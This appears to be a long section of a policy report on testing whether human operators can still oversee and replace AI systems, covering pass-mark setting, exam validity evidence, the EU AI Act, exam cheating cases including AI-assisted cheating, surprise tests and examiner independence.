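Flight tests for an instrument rating, which lets pilots fly in cloud, come closer to what such rules require. In one task, the examiner takes away particular primary flight displays, and the pilot has to fly an approach to land using the instruments that remain. The standard specifies which displays are missing, which matters because the same pilot could pass with one set covered and fail with another.

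If the rule for a grid control room is only that operators must work "without AI", a crew could switch off the chat assistant that recommends what to do, keep using other AI aids, and honestly believe it was following the rule. The alarm screen may still use machine learning to put the most important alarm at the top, and the demand forecast on the wall may come from a model that ran an hour ago. The printed restart plan may be one that an AI wrote last week for this very fault.

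A usable definition would name each system and its state. For the grid test, it might include the following:

- The recommendation tool, the AI alarm sorting and the AI demand forecast are off, and the examiner has removed their earlier output from the screens.
- Operators keep the ordinary displays, unsorted alarms, telephones, a calculator and the printed procedures in force 90 days earlier.
- Automatic protection that disconnects damaged equipment stays on.
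- Anything not on the list of allowed tools is forbidden until the examiner approves it.

The last item matters most as technology changes. A list of permitted tools excludes new ones by default, while a list of banned products goes out of date with the next software update. The permitted list also needs version numbers, because an ordinary tool can gain AI features without changing its name.

The rules also need to specify whether candidates know that the automation has failed. Announcing that the AI is off tests whether people can carry on without it, while leaving it on and having it give a wrong recommendation tests whether they notice the error. A reactor simulator can test both abilities by having an emergency pump fail to start automatically, so that the operators have to notice the failure and start the pump by hand. A crew might pass one version and fail the other, so an agreement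 that promises both abilities needs both tests.

### Setting the mark with the Angoff method

Once the tasks are chosen, someone has to decide how well people must do them to pass. The reactor operators' written exam has a fixed pass mark of 80%. How strict that is depends largely on which questions the exam writers choose.

A common alternative comes from *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1971), a chapter by the American testing specialist William Angoff. The version that most exam boards use today appears in a footnote to that chapter. A panel of people who know the job imagines a candidate who is only just competent. Each panel member estimates the chance that this candidate would get each test item right. The organisers average the estimates for each item, then add up the averages to get the pass mark.

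Here is an invented example with three judges and five items, based on the failed power line on a hot afternoon:

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the failed line among unsorted alarms | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Work out how much demand to cut | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Choose a district without a hospital | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Give the order by telephone and check that it is understood | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
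| Notice that one meter reading is false | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Total | 3.55 | 3.80 | 3.30 | 3.55 |

The pass mark is 3.55 out of 5, or 71%. Judge B alone would have set it at 76%, and Judge C at 66%. They disagree most about the false meter reading. In practice, panels usually discuss such gaps and revise their estimates, often after seeing how real candidates did.

The estimates are the weak part of the method. In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), Impara and Plake asked 26 science teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on a test. The teachers weren't very accurate, and they did worse at predicting borderline pupils than the class as a whole. Real results can help, but judges may rely on them too heavily. Clauser and colleagues (2009) gave judges for a medical licensing exam some altered performance data, and the judges adjusted their estimates to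 fit the false data too.

If the judges setting the pass mark for an unaided test have worked alongside AI for years, their idea of a barely competent operator may have slipped along with everyone's skill. They could then set a mark that most staff can pass but that is too low to show they could keep the grid running. One safeguard would be to check the mark against the physical task, for example by using a simulator to find how quickly an operator must cut demand to stop other lines overloading.

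### False passes and false fails

Candidates can't score 3.55 on five items, so the organisers have to round. It turns out to matter a great deal which way they go. Take the barely competent operator from the table, and compare them with a weak operator who has a 40% chance on every item. If success on one item doesn't affect the others, these are the chances of a wrong result:

| Pass mark | Barely competent operator fails | Weak operator passes |
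|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 5 | 13% | 32% |
| 4 out of 5 | 46% | 9% |
| 5 out of 5 | 85% | 1% |

Raising the mark from 3 to 4 prevents most of the false passes, but it also fails nearly half of the barely competent operators. No pass mark removes both errors, so the choice depends on whether it does more harm to leave a weak operator at the desk or to lose a competent one from a control room that may already be short of staff. The number of each error across a whole workforce also depends on how many weak operators there are.

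A longer test gives more reliable results. An operator with an 85% chance on every item would fail the five-item test about 16% of the time with a pass mark of 4. With 50 such items and a pass mark of 36, that operator would fail less than 1% of the time, and the weak operator would almost never pass. The barely competent operator would still fail about half the time, because the method sets the pass mark at that operator's expected score. Fifty simulated emergencies cost much more to run than fifty written questions, so practical tests tend to have few items and less certain results.

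Adding up points also lets an operator miss the false meter reading, get everything else right and pass with 4 out of 5. If that mistake could black out a city, the designers might make the item compulsory. Everyone who passed would then have noticed the bad reading once. But in the example, the barely competent operator's chance of failing would rise from 46% to 65%, while the weak operator's chance of passing would fall only from 9% to 7%. Designers should therefore save compulsory items for the few errors that nothing else would catch, much as the reactor exam does with its critical steps.

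### Whether passing predicts good work

A carefully set pass mark is of little use if people who do well on the test don't do well at work. Researchers can't compare reactor operators by their results because accidents are too rare, but hospital deaths are common enough to compare doctors.

*The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) is a study of 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was about 4% lower among patients whose doctors had scored 20 points higher (roughly one standard deviation) on one part of the US licensing exam.

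*The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues, 2024) is a second study of Pennsylvania hospitals, and it also included doctors who had trained in the United States. It covers 196,881 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019 for five conditions, including heart failure and pneumonia, under 1,765 doctors. An exam score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.5% lower odds of death in hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.90 to 0.99, so the true reduction in odds could be as small as 1% or as large as 10%.

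Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* covers 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 stays by older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, so high scorers couldn't look better merely because they worked at better hospitals. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays.

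The same researchers also found that high ratings from supervisors during these doctors' training were not associated with lower mortality. An exam marked by outsiders therefore predicted outcomes better than the opinions of people who had watched the doctors work for years. This gives some support to testing staff rather than asking their employer about them, although supervisors may have been reluctant to give low ratings.

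These exams test knowledge on paper or on a screen. A Canadian clinical skills exam was closer to a demonstration, because candidates examined actors who played patients while an examiner watched. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities*, followed 3,424 doctors for up to 12 years. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more complaints. Complaints are a reasonable measure of communication, which that part of the exam tested, but a poor measure of whether a doctor gave the right treatment.

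#### Why this doesn't show that exams improve care

Doctors who score well may also be more diligent or have trained in better programmes, and either could improve patients' survival even if the exam had no effect. Hospitals don't assign patients at random, and a patient's survival depends on nurses and other doctors as well as the doctor named on the file. Comparing doctors within one hospital partly addresses these problems but can't rule out other differences between the doctors. Several of the researchers in the two 2024 studies also worked for the organisations that run the exams.

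To find out whether a requirement improves care, researchers need to compare similar doctors who do and don't face it. A change in American rules made something close to this comparison possible. Internists certified from 1990 onwards had to renew their certificates, which included passing another exam, while those certified earlier were exempt. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991 with 974 certified in 1989. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose by almost the same amount in both groups, so there was no sign that the requirement reduced them. It may have saved some money, because costs grew slightly less among the patients of doctors who had to renew, by about 2.5% of the average cost.

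An inspector checking a delegation limit only needs the test to distinguish people who can do the work from people who can't, so a correlation is useful evidence even if the test doesn't improve anyone. The studies show that higher scores go with somewhat better results among qualified doctors, but nearly everyone in them had passed, so they don't show that the pass mark is in the right place. The correlation could also weaken if a company's contracts depended on the results and its staff rehearsed for the test.

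### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 26 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". These systems include some of the AI used in hiring, credit scoring and the safe operation of electricity supply. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that the overseer can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

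The Act doesn't prescribe a test for those people, a pass mark, or an interval for retesting. An employer can decide for itself that its staff are competent. Article 4 separately asks firms to ensure that staff who use AI have enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use it sensibly and recognise its risks. According to the European Commission's published answers on Article 4, firms don't have to measure what their employees know, and an internal record of training can be enough. That gives an inspector the same sort of paperwork to check as a seafarer's rest record.

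A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk duties without adding a test for overseers. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The first date was originally 2 August 2026. When the Commission proposed the amendment in 2025, it also wanted to replace the firms' literacy duty with a duty on governments to encourage literacy.

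The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox criticises the Act for largely assuming a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. The law can guarantee that an override button exists, but the person next to it may no longer be able to tell when to press it. A literacy course wouldn't solve this, because a grid operator can understand automation bias and still have forgotten how to restart a power station.

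### A minimum level of understanding

In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding a person must keep to provide real oversight of an AI in a particular job. To meet it, the overseer must be able to check more than whether an output looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and hand a case to someone else.

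Lin and colleagues propose a standard that is less demanding than being able to do the whole job. They expect a programmer to understand how the software can fail, but not to remember the exact syntax of a language. A doctor needs to spot contradictions and put together a list of possible diagnoses, but doesn't have to make every diagnosis without AI. This standard suits an agreement that promises meaningful supervision, but it is too low for one that promises staff could take over when the AI is unavailable.

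Lin and colleagues suggest checks that go well beyond the Act's requirements. Without AI help, programmers would diagnose planted bugs and doctors would review patient charts containing deliberate errors. Institutions would repeat these checks periodically because the skill fades. Lin and colleagues add that independence doesn't have to mean a ban on all tools, so test designers again need to list which ones candidates may keep.

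Strength in one of the three abilities can't make up for weakness in another, so adding the scores together, as is usual with the Angoff method, would be a mistake. A doctor who is excellent at checking outputs but never recognises when to escalate would fall below the threshold even with a high total. Each ability would need its own pass mark, which gives competent people more chances to fail. If they have a 90% chance of passing each of three tests, and the results are independent, only about 73% will pass all three.

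Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse once understanding falls below a critical level, rather than getting steadily worse. The AI fills the gap in routine work, which hides the loss until an unusual case requires reasoning that the person can no longer do. If they are right, the pass mark should be set safely above that level. But they report no experiment that locates it and give no numerical threshold for any job. They respond to the objection that the idea is too abstract by saying that each field has to fill in its own details.

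They describe the threshold as a precondition for accountability, not a regulatory proposal. They say that if people can't meet it, the institution should redesign how staff work with the AI, narrow the human role or add a second reviewer, or move responsibility to a team that does understand the work. It shouldn't keep the same person in place to take the blame. Under a competence clause, a failed test could therefore be grounds for reducing what the AI is allowed to do, as well as for retraining the person who failed.

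## Stopping outside help, leaked answers and rehearsed performances

If a failed test can force a company to use less AI, the company has a reason to make sure nobody fails, and so do its staff, who may fear for their jobs. Some kinds of cheating need only a dishonest candidate, while others need help from colleagues or the employer. When one country inspects another, the inspected country's government may also help candidates cheat. Candidates can fool even an examiner who takes no bribes and marks strictly.

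### Impostors

The simplest way to cheat on a test is to have someone more capable take it. In the Vyapam scandal, which came to light in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh in 2013, brokers hired impostors to sit medical entrance exams for paying candidates. They also arranged the seating so that weak candidates could copy from strong ones beside them. In 2017 India's Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of 634 students' admissions, some of which dated back nearly a decade.

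Exam centres usually check a photo ID at the door. Some also take a fingerprint or face scan, which they can later compare with the person who turns up to work. An ID check is much less use to a foreign inspector, because the government under inspection issues the ID and could give a skilled grid operator a genuine passport in a weaker operator's name.

Inspectors would therefore need their own photographs and fingerprints to check candidates against on test day. They could collect these on an early visit from everyone on the post-holder register, the list of people who hold a covered job. But a state could fill the register with skilled people who never work a shift. To catch that, inspectors would have to compare the register with shift schedules and door-entry logs, or turn up unannounced and see who is at the desk. So a demonstration still depends on at least one kind of record, one that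 ties the person tested to the job.

### Hidden help from AI

In April 2026 a South Korean candidate surnamed Han answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage of the national exam for tax accountants. Three months later he ranked first overall after the written second stage. Jung (2026), in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*, reports that Han confessed in November to cheating with AI. Han also admitted cheating in the first stage of the exam for certified public accountants.

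The Korea Times' *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam cheating* (2026) describes how Han photographed the questions with a miniature camera inside a correction-tape dispenser. A button on a modified calculator sent the pictures from his smartphone to a laptop at home, where generative AI solved the questions. The answers came back to a tiny monitor he had with him.

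This was an ordinary exam in a supervised room. Four proctors told the agency running the exam that they had noticed nothing suspicious, and the agency at first found no concrete evidence of cheating. Han drew attention because his marks were so high and he posted them online with an account of how he had taught himself. Tax specialists thought the first-stage score was nearly impossible, although they guessed that he had used smart glasses. As Jung points out, a less conspicuous score might never have led to a confession. A more careful cheat could get a few questions wrong on purpose.

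The authorities must now find out how many others did the same. Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) reports a review of 528 categories of national qualification, and raises the question of how investigators can prove misconduct without penalising honest candidates. In early December a Seoul court refused to have Han arrested because it saw little risk that he would flee or destroy evidence. A day earlier, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul court issues arrest warrant for test-taker over AI-aided cheating* (2026), a court had issued a warrant for someone accused of using banned devices in a university entrance exam.

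Officials plan to use radio-frequency detectors and specialist inspectors, and exam organisers are banning smart glasses. The Korea Daily's *AI Cheating* (2026) notes that the detectors still need field testing and a lot of money. Some education researchers want to replace memory questions with analytical ones that AI can't easily answer. This looks like a poor long-term defence, because AI keeps getting better at analysis and an exam too hard for AI may also be too hard for most competent people.

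Some of the students under suspicion had a more promising idea and offered to retake their tests while others watched. A retest doesn't prove whether someone cheated the first time, but an inspector who wants to measure present ability doesn't need to know that.

#### A class that took both kinds of exam

TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* reports that Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, came to suspect that most of his students had used AI in a take-home exam, and made them sit the final in person. According to Austin (2026), in *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final*, the average on the take-home exam was 96 out of 100, and 40 of the 86 students had perfect scores. In past years the average had been between 65 and 80. After Serrano announced the change, 18 students dropped the course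 and nine more didn't turn up for the final. Of those 27, 22 had scored 100 at home. The students who sat the final averaged 48.

Other differences could explain part of that fall. The students had unlimited time at home, the two exams had different questions, and the class was roughly three times its usual size, perhaps because the promise of take-home exams had attracted weaker students. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for why the 22 students with perfect scores left. Their departure also shows that inspectors should count the people who avoid a stricter retest, because the average score of those who stay leaves out some of the most likely cheats.

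### What exam bodies have tried

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with more than 250,000 members, began offering remote exams during the pandemic and has since largely stopped. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that safeguards could no longer keep up with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. ACCA's explanation to students, *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, is vaguer and refers to evolving technology without mentioning AI.

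Since March 2026, ACCA has held its scheduled exams in centres except in countries that have none. It cancels the result of anyone who sits a remote exam outside the country they booked for, which stops students from travelling to a place with looser rules. One diploma, in sustainability, can still be taken remotely everywhere. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) lists medical needs as another exception, but ACCA tells students who need extra support that its centres will accommodate them.

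An exam centre is clearly better than a bedroom with a webcam because the examiner decides what comes into the room. But Han's exam also had a room and proctors, so these aren't enough on their own. If a competence clause allowed remote tests wherever there was no suitable simulator, a cheating state would have a reason not to build one.

China has tried to stop outside help by restricting AI services during an exam. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Chinese AI companies had disabled some features during the hours of the national university entrance exam, which more than 13 million people were due to sit. Chatbots from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot stopped answering questions about photographs of exam papers, for example. This works best for an exam that the whole country sits at the same time, and it doesn't block foreign services or models that people have downloaded to their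 own computers. It would also be less reliable between rival countries, because the government whose operators were being tested would be the one telling the AI companies what to switch off.

#### Detecting computer help in chess

Chess federations have dealt with hidden computer help for longer than most exam bodies, because a program running on a phone can beat the best human players. At major tournaments, arbiters scan players with metal detectors. Organisers may also delay the online broadcast so that an accomplice elsewhere can't follow the game live.

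The International Chess Federation, FIDE, also uses a statistical check developed by Kenneth Regan, an American computer scientist. For each position in a game, it estimates how likely someone with the player's rating is to choose the computer's top move. It then measures how much more often the player chose that move than expected. In 2019, the grandmaster Igors Rausis used a telephone in the toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE officials had already been watching him, partly because of Regan's analysis. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title.

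A statistical result alone is weak evidence of cheating. About one honest player in 740 will score at least three standard deviations above expectation by chance, so a federation that checked 10,000 honest players would find 13 or 14 such results. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest players but miss people who cheat sparingly. Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, has said that he would need help at only one or two moments in a game.

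An operator's test produces far less data than a chess career, but the same approach could still pick out people to retest. An operator who did badly last year and almost perfectly this year may have practised hard or had help, so a second test on a new fault would be fairer than a penalty.

#### Help inside a simulator

Han's method depended on photographing written questions. In a control-room test, a hidden microphone could instead pick up the alarms and the crew's conversation, and an AI could reply through an earpiece. Metal detectors, a search and a room that blocks radio signals would make this harder. Operators also need telephones to do their job, so the examiner should connect every line to someone playing the part of a power station or a neighbouring control room.

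The simulator is a bigger risk, because the company usually owns it. Its software could highlight the most urgent alarm or display a recommendation that looks like an ordinary message. Inspectors would have to compare the screens with the list of permitted tools. They could also put an untrained person at the desk to check whether the screens show what to do.

### Leaked scenarios

In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee that stores enriched uranium, defended the site against mock attacks. They did much better than computer simulations had predicted, which made the site's manager suspicious. The US Department of Energy's inspector general reported in 2004 that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations of the attacks shortly beforehand, and concluded that the results were unreliable.

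Current and former guards also told the investigators about tricks from earlier years. They said that guards had learned before some exercises which building the attackers would target, that managers had replaced less prepared guards with better ones for the day, and that some guards had covered the laser sensors that registered hits. An outside examiner would have seen real guards physically carrying out the exercise, and could still have misjudged how well the site could defend itself on an ordinary night.

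If inspectors chose the crew at random, managers would not be able to send their best people. The leak needs a different remedy. The Y-12 case suggests that experts should estimate in advance how a competent crew would do, so that a result far above the estimate is a reason to investigate. Inspectors can also check whether crews act before they have enough information. A crew that starts to restore power on the correct line before anyone has looked at the display has probably seen the scenario beforehand.

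The US exam for reactor operators limits how many people can leak it. The federal manual requires anyone who knows the exam's content to sign a security agreement, after which they may not train the candidates. An international test could go further by choosing the scenario only after the crew has entered the simulator.

Crews can also leak a scenario to one another after the test. Suppose eight crews have taken the test, and the examiner draws each scenario at random from the same list, with repeats allowed. If the list has five scenarios, the ninth crew has an 83% chance of getting one that an earlier crew faced. If it has 50, the chance is 15%. A long list is also less useful to steal, because a crew that has learned to handle 50 different emergencies has learned a good part of the job.

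### Answers shared between colleagues

The officers who control America's land-based nuclear missiles took monthly written tests on their duties. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers, some of them by text message. Investigators had discovered this while looking into illegal drugs. Within two weeks, the number of officers implicated, either for cheating or for knowing about it, rose from 34 to 92, about half of the missile crew members at the base. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders from their posts. The colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned, and dozens of junior officers faced discipline.

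The big accounting firms have had similar scandals on a larger scale. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined KPMG $50 million because its auditors had shared answers to training exams and the firm had used stolen information about regulators' inspections. Some auditors had also found they could lower the pass mark by changing a number in the exam's web link. A few passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct.

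The SEC then fined Ernst & Young (EY) $100 million in 2022. It found that 49 of the firm's audit professionals had sent or received answer keys to ethics exams for accountants, and that hundreds more had cheated on other courses. The firm had also withheld evidence of this from the SEC's investigators. In 2024 the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over answer-sharing among hundreds of staff, including senior leaders, between 2017 and 2022. It also fined the firm's former head of assurance $150,000 and barred him permanently.

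Even people who had passed demanding professional exams or were responsible for nuclear weapons cheated. In each case, many colleagues took the same test, often at different times, and thought of it as a chore. Giving each person different questions removes much of the opportunity to cheat. Examiners can also look for identical wrong answers, which are much stronger evidence of copying than identical right ones. The KPMG case gives inspectors a reason to check which pass mark the software actually applied.

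#### Did the demand for perfection cause the cheating?

Missile officers needed 90% to pass their tests, but many felt they needed 100%. Commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote. Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force's top civilian, concluded after visiting the missile bases that officers had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass. The Air Force later marked the monthly tests only as pass or fail.

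Some evidence supports James's view. When the Air Force retested its launch officers across the country that January, about 95% passed and only 22 failed, so most evidently knew the material. If the cheats were about as able as their colleagues, most of them would have passed without cheating.

But officers caught cheating have a reason to blame the system. Officers at the other two missile bases worked under the same pressure, yet the Air Force reported cheating only at Malmstrom. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, said cheating was already common then. Staff at the audit firms generally needed only a pass, yet some still cheated. According to the SEC, EY employees said they had cheated because they were busy with other work or had repeatedly failed the exams.

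The demand for perfection probably led some officers to cheat who would otherwise have had no reason to. It can't fully explain the cheating, since people also cheat when the standard is modest, and those who expect to fail a pass-or-fail test still have a reason to cheat.

An agreement on AI could put the same pressure on a whole company if it required every employee to pass. If 40 competent operators each have a 95% chance of passing, and their results are independent, the chance that all 40 pass is only 13%. The company would usually have to choose between admitting a breach and hiding a failure. An agreement that allowed a few failures, followed by retraining and a retest, would give it less reason to lie. Inspectors could then treat a long run of perfect results as a warning sign.

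### Rehearsed emergencies

A candidate can follow every rule and still give a misleading performance. If the examiner always makes the same pump fail ten minutes into the session, a crew can learn to fix that pump without being able to recognise any other fault. Two experiments tested how much airline pilots' performance depends on knowing what is coming.

#### Familiar emergencies at unfamiliar moments

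Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them three emergencies that their regular training and tests already covered. These were a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, a sudden change in the wind near the ground (wind shear), and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced every emergency once as it normally appears in training and once in less predictable circumstances, as it might happen on a real flight.

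The pilots responded appropriately and much like one another when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but less appropriately and with great variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* adds that they took longer to respond to the unexpected emergencies. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots were getting plenty of practice in carrying out a response, but little in recognising an emergency and choosing the right response.

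In a routine check, the examiner has effectively recognised the fault for the candidate. At work, an AI may do this by sorting the alarms and naming the fault. A crew could therefore pass every year on the tasks it still practises while losing the ability to recognise faults itself.

#### The same stall, expected and unexpected

The report of the 2013 experiment included no check that the unexpected events had surprised the pilots. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) designed the experiment in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* to fill that gap. They recruited 20 working airline pilots with an average of almost 7,000 flying hours. The pilots were briefed on how to recover from a stall, then practised in the simulator with feedback, repeating the last exercise until they could do it properly. Then, without knowing that the practice had ended, each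 pilot went through the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise. Half had the surprise first.

In the expected version, the pilots knew that the aircraft would stall when they crossed a landmark after three minutes. In the surprise version, the researchers first told them that they were starting a new part of the experiment, on illusions that make pilots lose their sense of direction. Shortly before the landmark, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale displayed low down beside the throttle. While they were looking at it, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and the aircraft stalled.

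The deception worked. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 on average, compared with 1.4 for the expected stall. Landman and colleagues scored them on four steps based on the official recovery procedure:

| Step | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
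| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down enough to end the stall warning without setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Adjust the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot completed more of the steps when surprised than when expecting the stall, and 14 completed fewer. The second row shows the largest change, but this doesn't mean that 14 surprised pilots pulled the nose up, because a pilot who pushed it down while rolling hard to level the wings also missed that step. Pulling the nose up is the more dangerous mistake, and real crews have made it. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* cites the 2009 Colgan Air crash in New York state, in which the crew pulled back during an unexpected stall and overrode the automatic safety system.

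All 20 pilots recovered from both stalls, and none came close to a critical safety limit. They lost about 1,700 feet when surprised and 1,500 feet when not. The effect of surprise on a pass rate depends heavily on what the standard counts as success. An examiner who checked only whether the aircraft recovered would have passed everyone both times, but one who graded the procedure would have seen a steep decline when the pilots were surprised.

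The study also has limits. The surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds on average to react instead of 2.0, but they were looking away from their instruments, so distraction explains at least some of the delay. Many pilots missed steps even when they knew what was coming, and Landman and colleagues concede that fully trained pilots might cope better with surprise. But these pilots had practised stalls only minutes earlier, so operators who haven't handled a failure by hand for a year could do worse.

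Neither experiment gives a number that test designers can apply to a control room, but together they make it reasonable to treat a pass in a predictable test as showing roughly the best that a crew can do. To learn more, the examiner has to vary the fault, its timing and the events that come before it. That takes some effort, because people in a simulator expect trouble. A loud bang can startle them without testing whether they can work out what has gone wrong. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a later simulator study, used more scenarios meant to surprise pilots than to startle them, because its researchers expected surprise to be difficult to produce in enough of them. The events chosen to surprise pilots were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain.

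### First-look checks

Some American airlines already measure what pilots can do before they have warmed up. The Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Qualification Program lets an airline design its own training if it collects data to show that the training works. Some of this data comes from a "first look", in which instructors record how pilots perform selected manoeuvres at the start of a recurrent training session, before any briefing or practice on them. The pilots then train on the same manoeuvres until they meet the standard.

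The results show which skills fade between sessions. If many pilots do badly on one type of landing, the airline can schedule it more often. Because the main purpose is to improve the training, pilots don't lose their licence over a poor first look alone, so they have less reason to cheat.

An inspector could compare a crew's first attempt with one made after practice. Imagine a grid crew that, with the AI off, takes 60 minutes to restore power on its first attempt and 15 minutes after a morning of practice. It still has the skill but couldn't use it quickly in a sudden emergency, which an inspector who saw only the second attempt would miss. Another crew might take 60 minutes before practice and 50 after, which would suggest that its members need to relearn much of the job.

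Pilots know the date of a first look and can study at home, so it isn't a true surprise test. The airline also collects the data itself. In an agreement between rivals, outside examiners would have to watch the first attempt and make sure the crew hadn't practised the day before.

### How much notice to give

The right amount of notice depends on what the agreement requires. If staff must be able to take over the moment an AI fails, giving them two weeks to prepare would defeat the purpose of the test. If the company only has to be able to return to manual work within a month, a month's notice is fair, and the inspector should test how well the staff do at the end of it.

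The stricter promise requires notice shorter than the time it takes to restore a faded skill. Nobody knows how long that takes for most jobs, but inspectors could find out by testing some crews without warning and comparable crews with two weeks' warning. If the warned crews do much better, the usual notice is long enough for people to cram.

Inspectors can also reveal the details of a test in stages. A company might learn two days ahead that it must have a simulator and a relief crew ready. It would find out who is taking the test when the inspectors arrive, and what the fault is only when it happens. The standard, the allowed tools and the general range of tasks could be public all along. Staff need this information to prepare, and keeping it secret would add little security.

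When a test comes at short notice, a company can easily excuse its weakest operators by saying they are on holiday. Anti-doping officials face the same problem with athletes. Under the world anti-doping rules, top athletes have to name a place and a one-hour slot each day when testers can find them, and three missed tests or filing failures in 12 months count as a violation. This limit allows for an occasional honest mistake while still penalizing repeated failures. A competence clause could similarly require a company to say where its operators are and limit how many absences it can claim.

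#### Whether surprise tests are safe

People can mistake an unannounced drill for a real emergency. In January 2018 a night supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a missile drill while the day shift was taking over, and the day supervisor wasn't ready to oversee it. According to the Federal Communications Commission, the recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." An officer believed the threat was real and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

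Surprise tests should take place in a simulator that can't send commands to the real system, with another crew already running that system. The people being tested can know that it's a test without knowing what is about to happen. Similarly, American nuclear plants get advance notice of mock attacks because they need one group of guards for the exercise and another to protect the plant. Managers therefore need some notice to keep a test safe, but they don't need to know the scenario.

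#### Whether they are fair

Staff could also object that a surprise test might catch them tired, ill or distracted, and that one bad morning shouldn't end a career. Landman and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since surprise made experienced pilots perform considerably worse. If a panel set the pass mark with a well-prepared candidate in mind, an unannounced test would fail too many competent people. The panel should set the mark by imagining someone who is just good enough for the job and has had no warning.

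The rest of the objection is mostly about the consequences. Emergencies also happen when people are having a bad morning, so an unannounced first attempt is relevant evidence about whether the company can cope, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular person should lose their job. An agreement could count the first attempt only towards the company's result, excuse anyone who is ill or has just worked a night shift, and give each person training and a second attempt before their licence is at risk.

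## Choosing examiners who are free to fail people

A second attempt protects a competent operator who has a bad day, but it doesn't correct for an examiner who passes everyone. An examiner is independent if they can fail a candidate without losing pay, future work or standing. Even an examiner who has never taken a bribe can lack that freedom. Someone who gets half their income from one company may sincerely come to see a slow, hesitant recovery as good enough.

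### Who could do the job

An agreement on AI could draw its examiners from five places:

| Examiner | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner could lose by failing someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspector | Taxpayers | The regulator | No income, but perhaps the favour of superiors who want good results |
| Private examiner | The candidate | The candidate or their school | Future bookings |
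| Employer's own staff | The employer | The employer | Promotion, friendships, possibly the job |
| Rival firm's staff | The rival firm | The rival firm or an industry body | Lenient treatment when the roles are reversed |
| International inspector | Member states | The international body | Access to the country, or support for their next contract |

In an ordinary licensing system, a government inspector has the least to lose by failing candidates, because the salary is the same whether they pass or fail. But when one state is checking another, the inspected state's inspectors work for the side that wants a pass, so they are in much the same position as a company's own staff.

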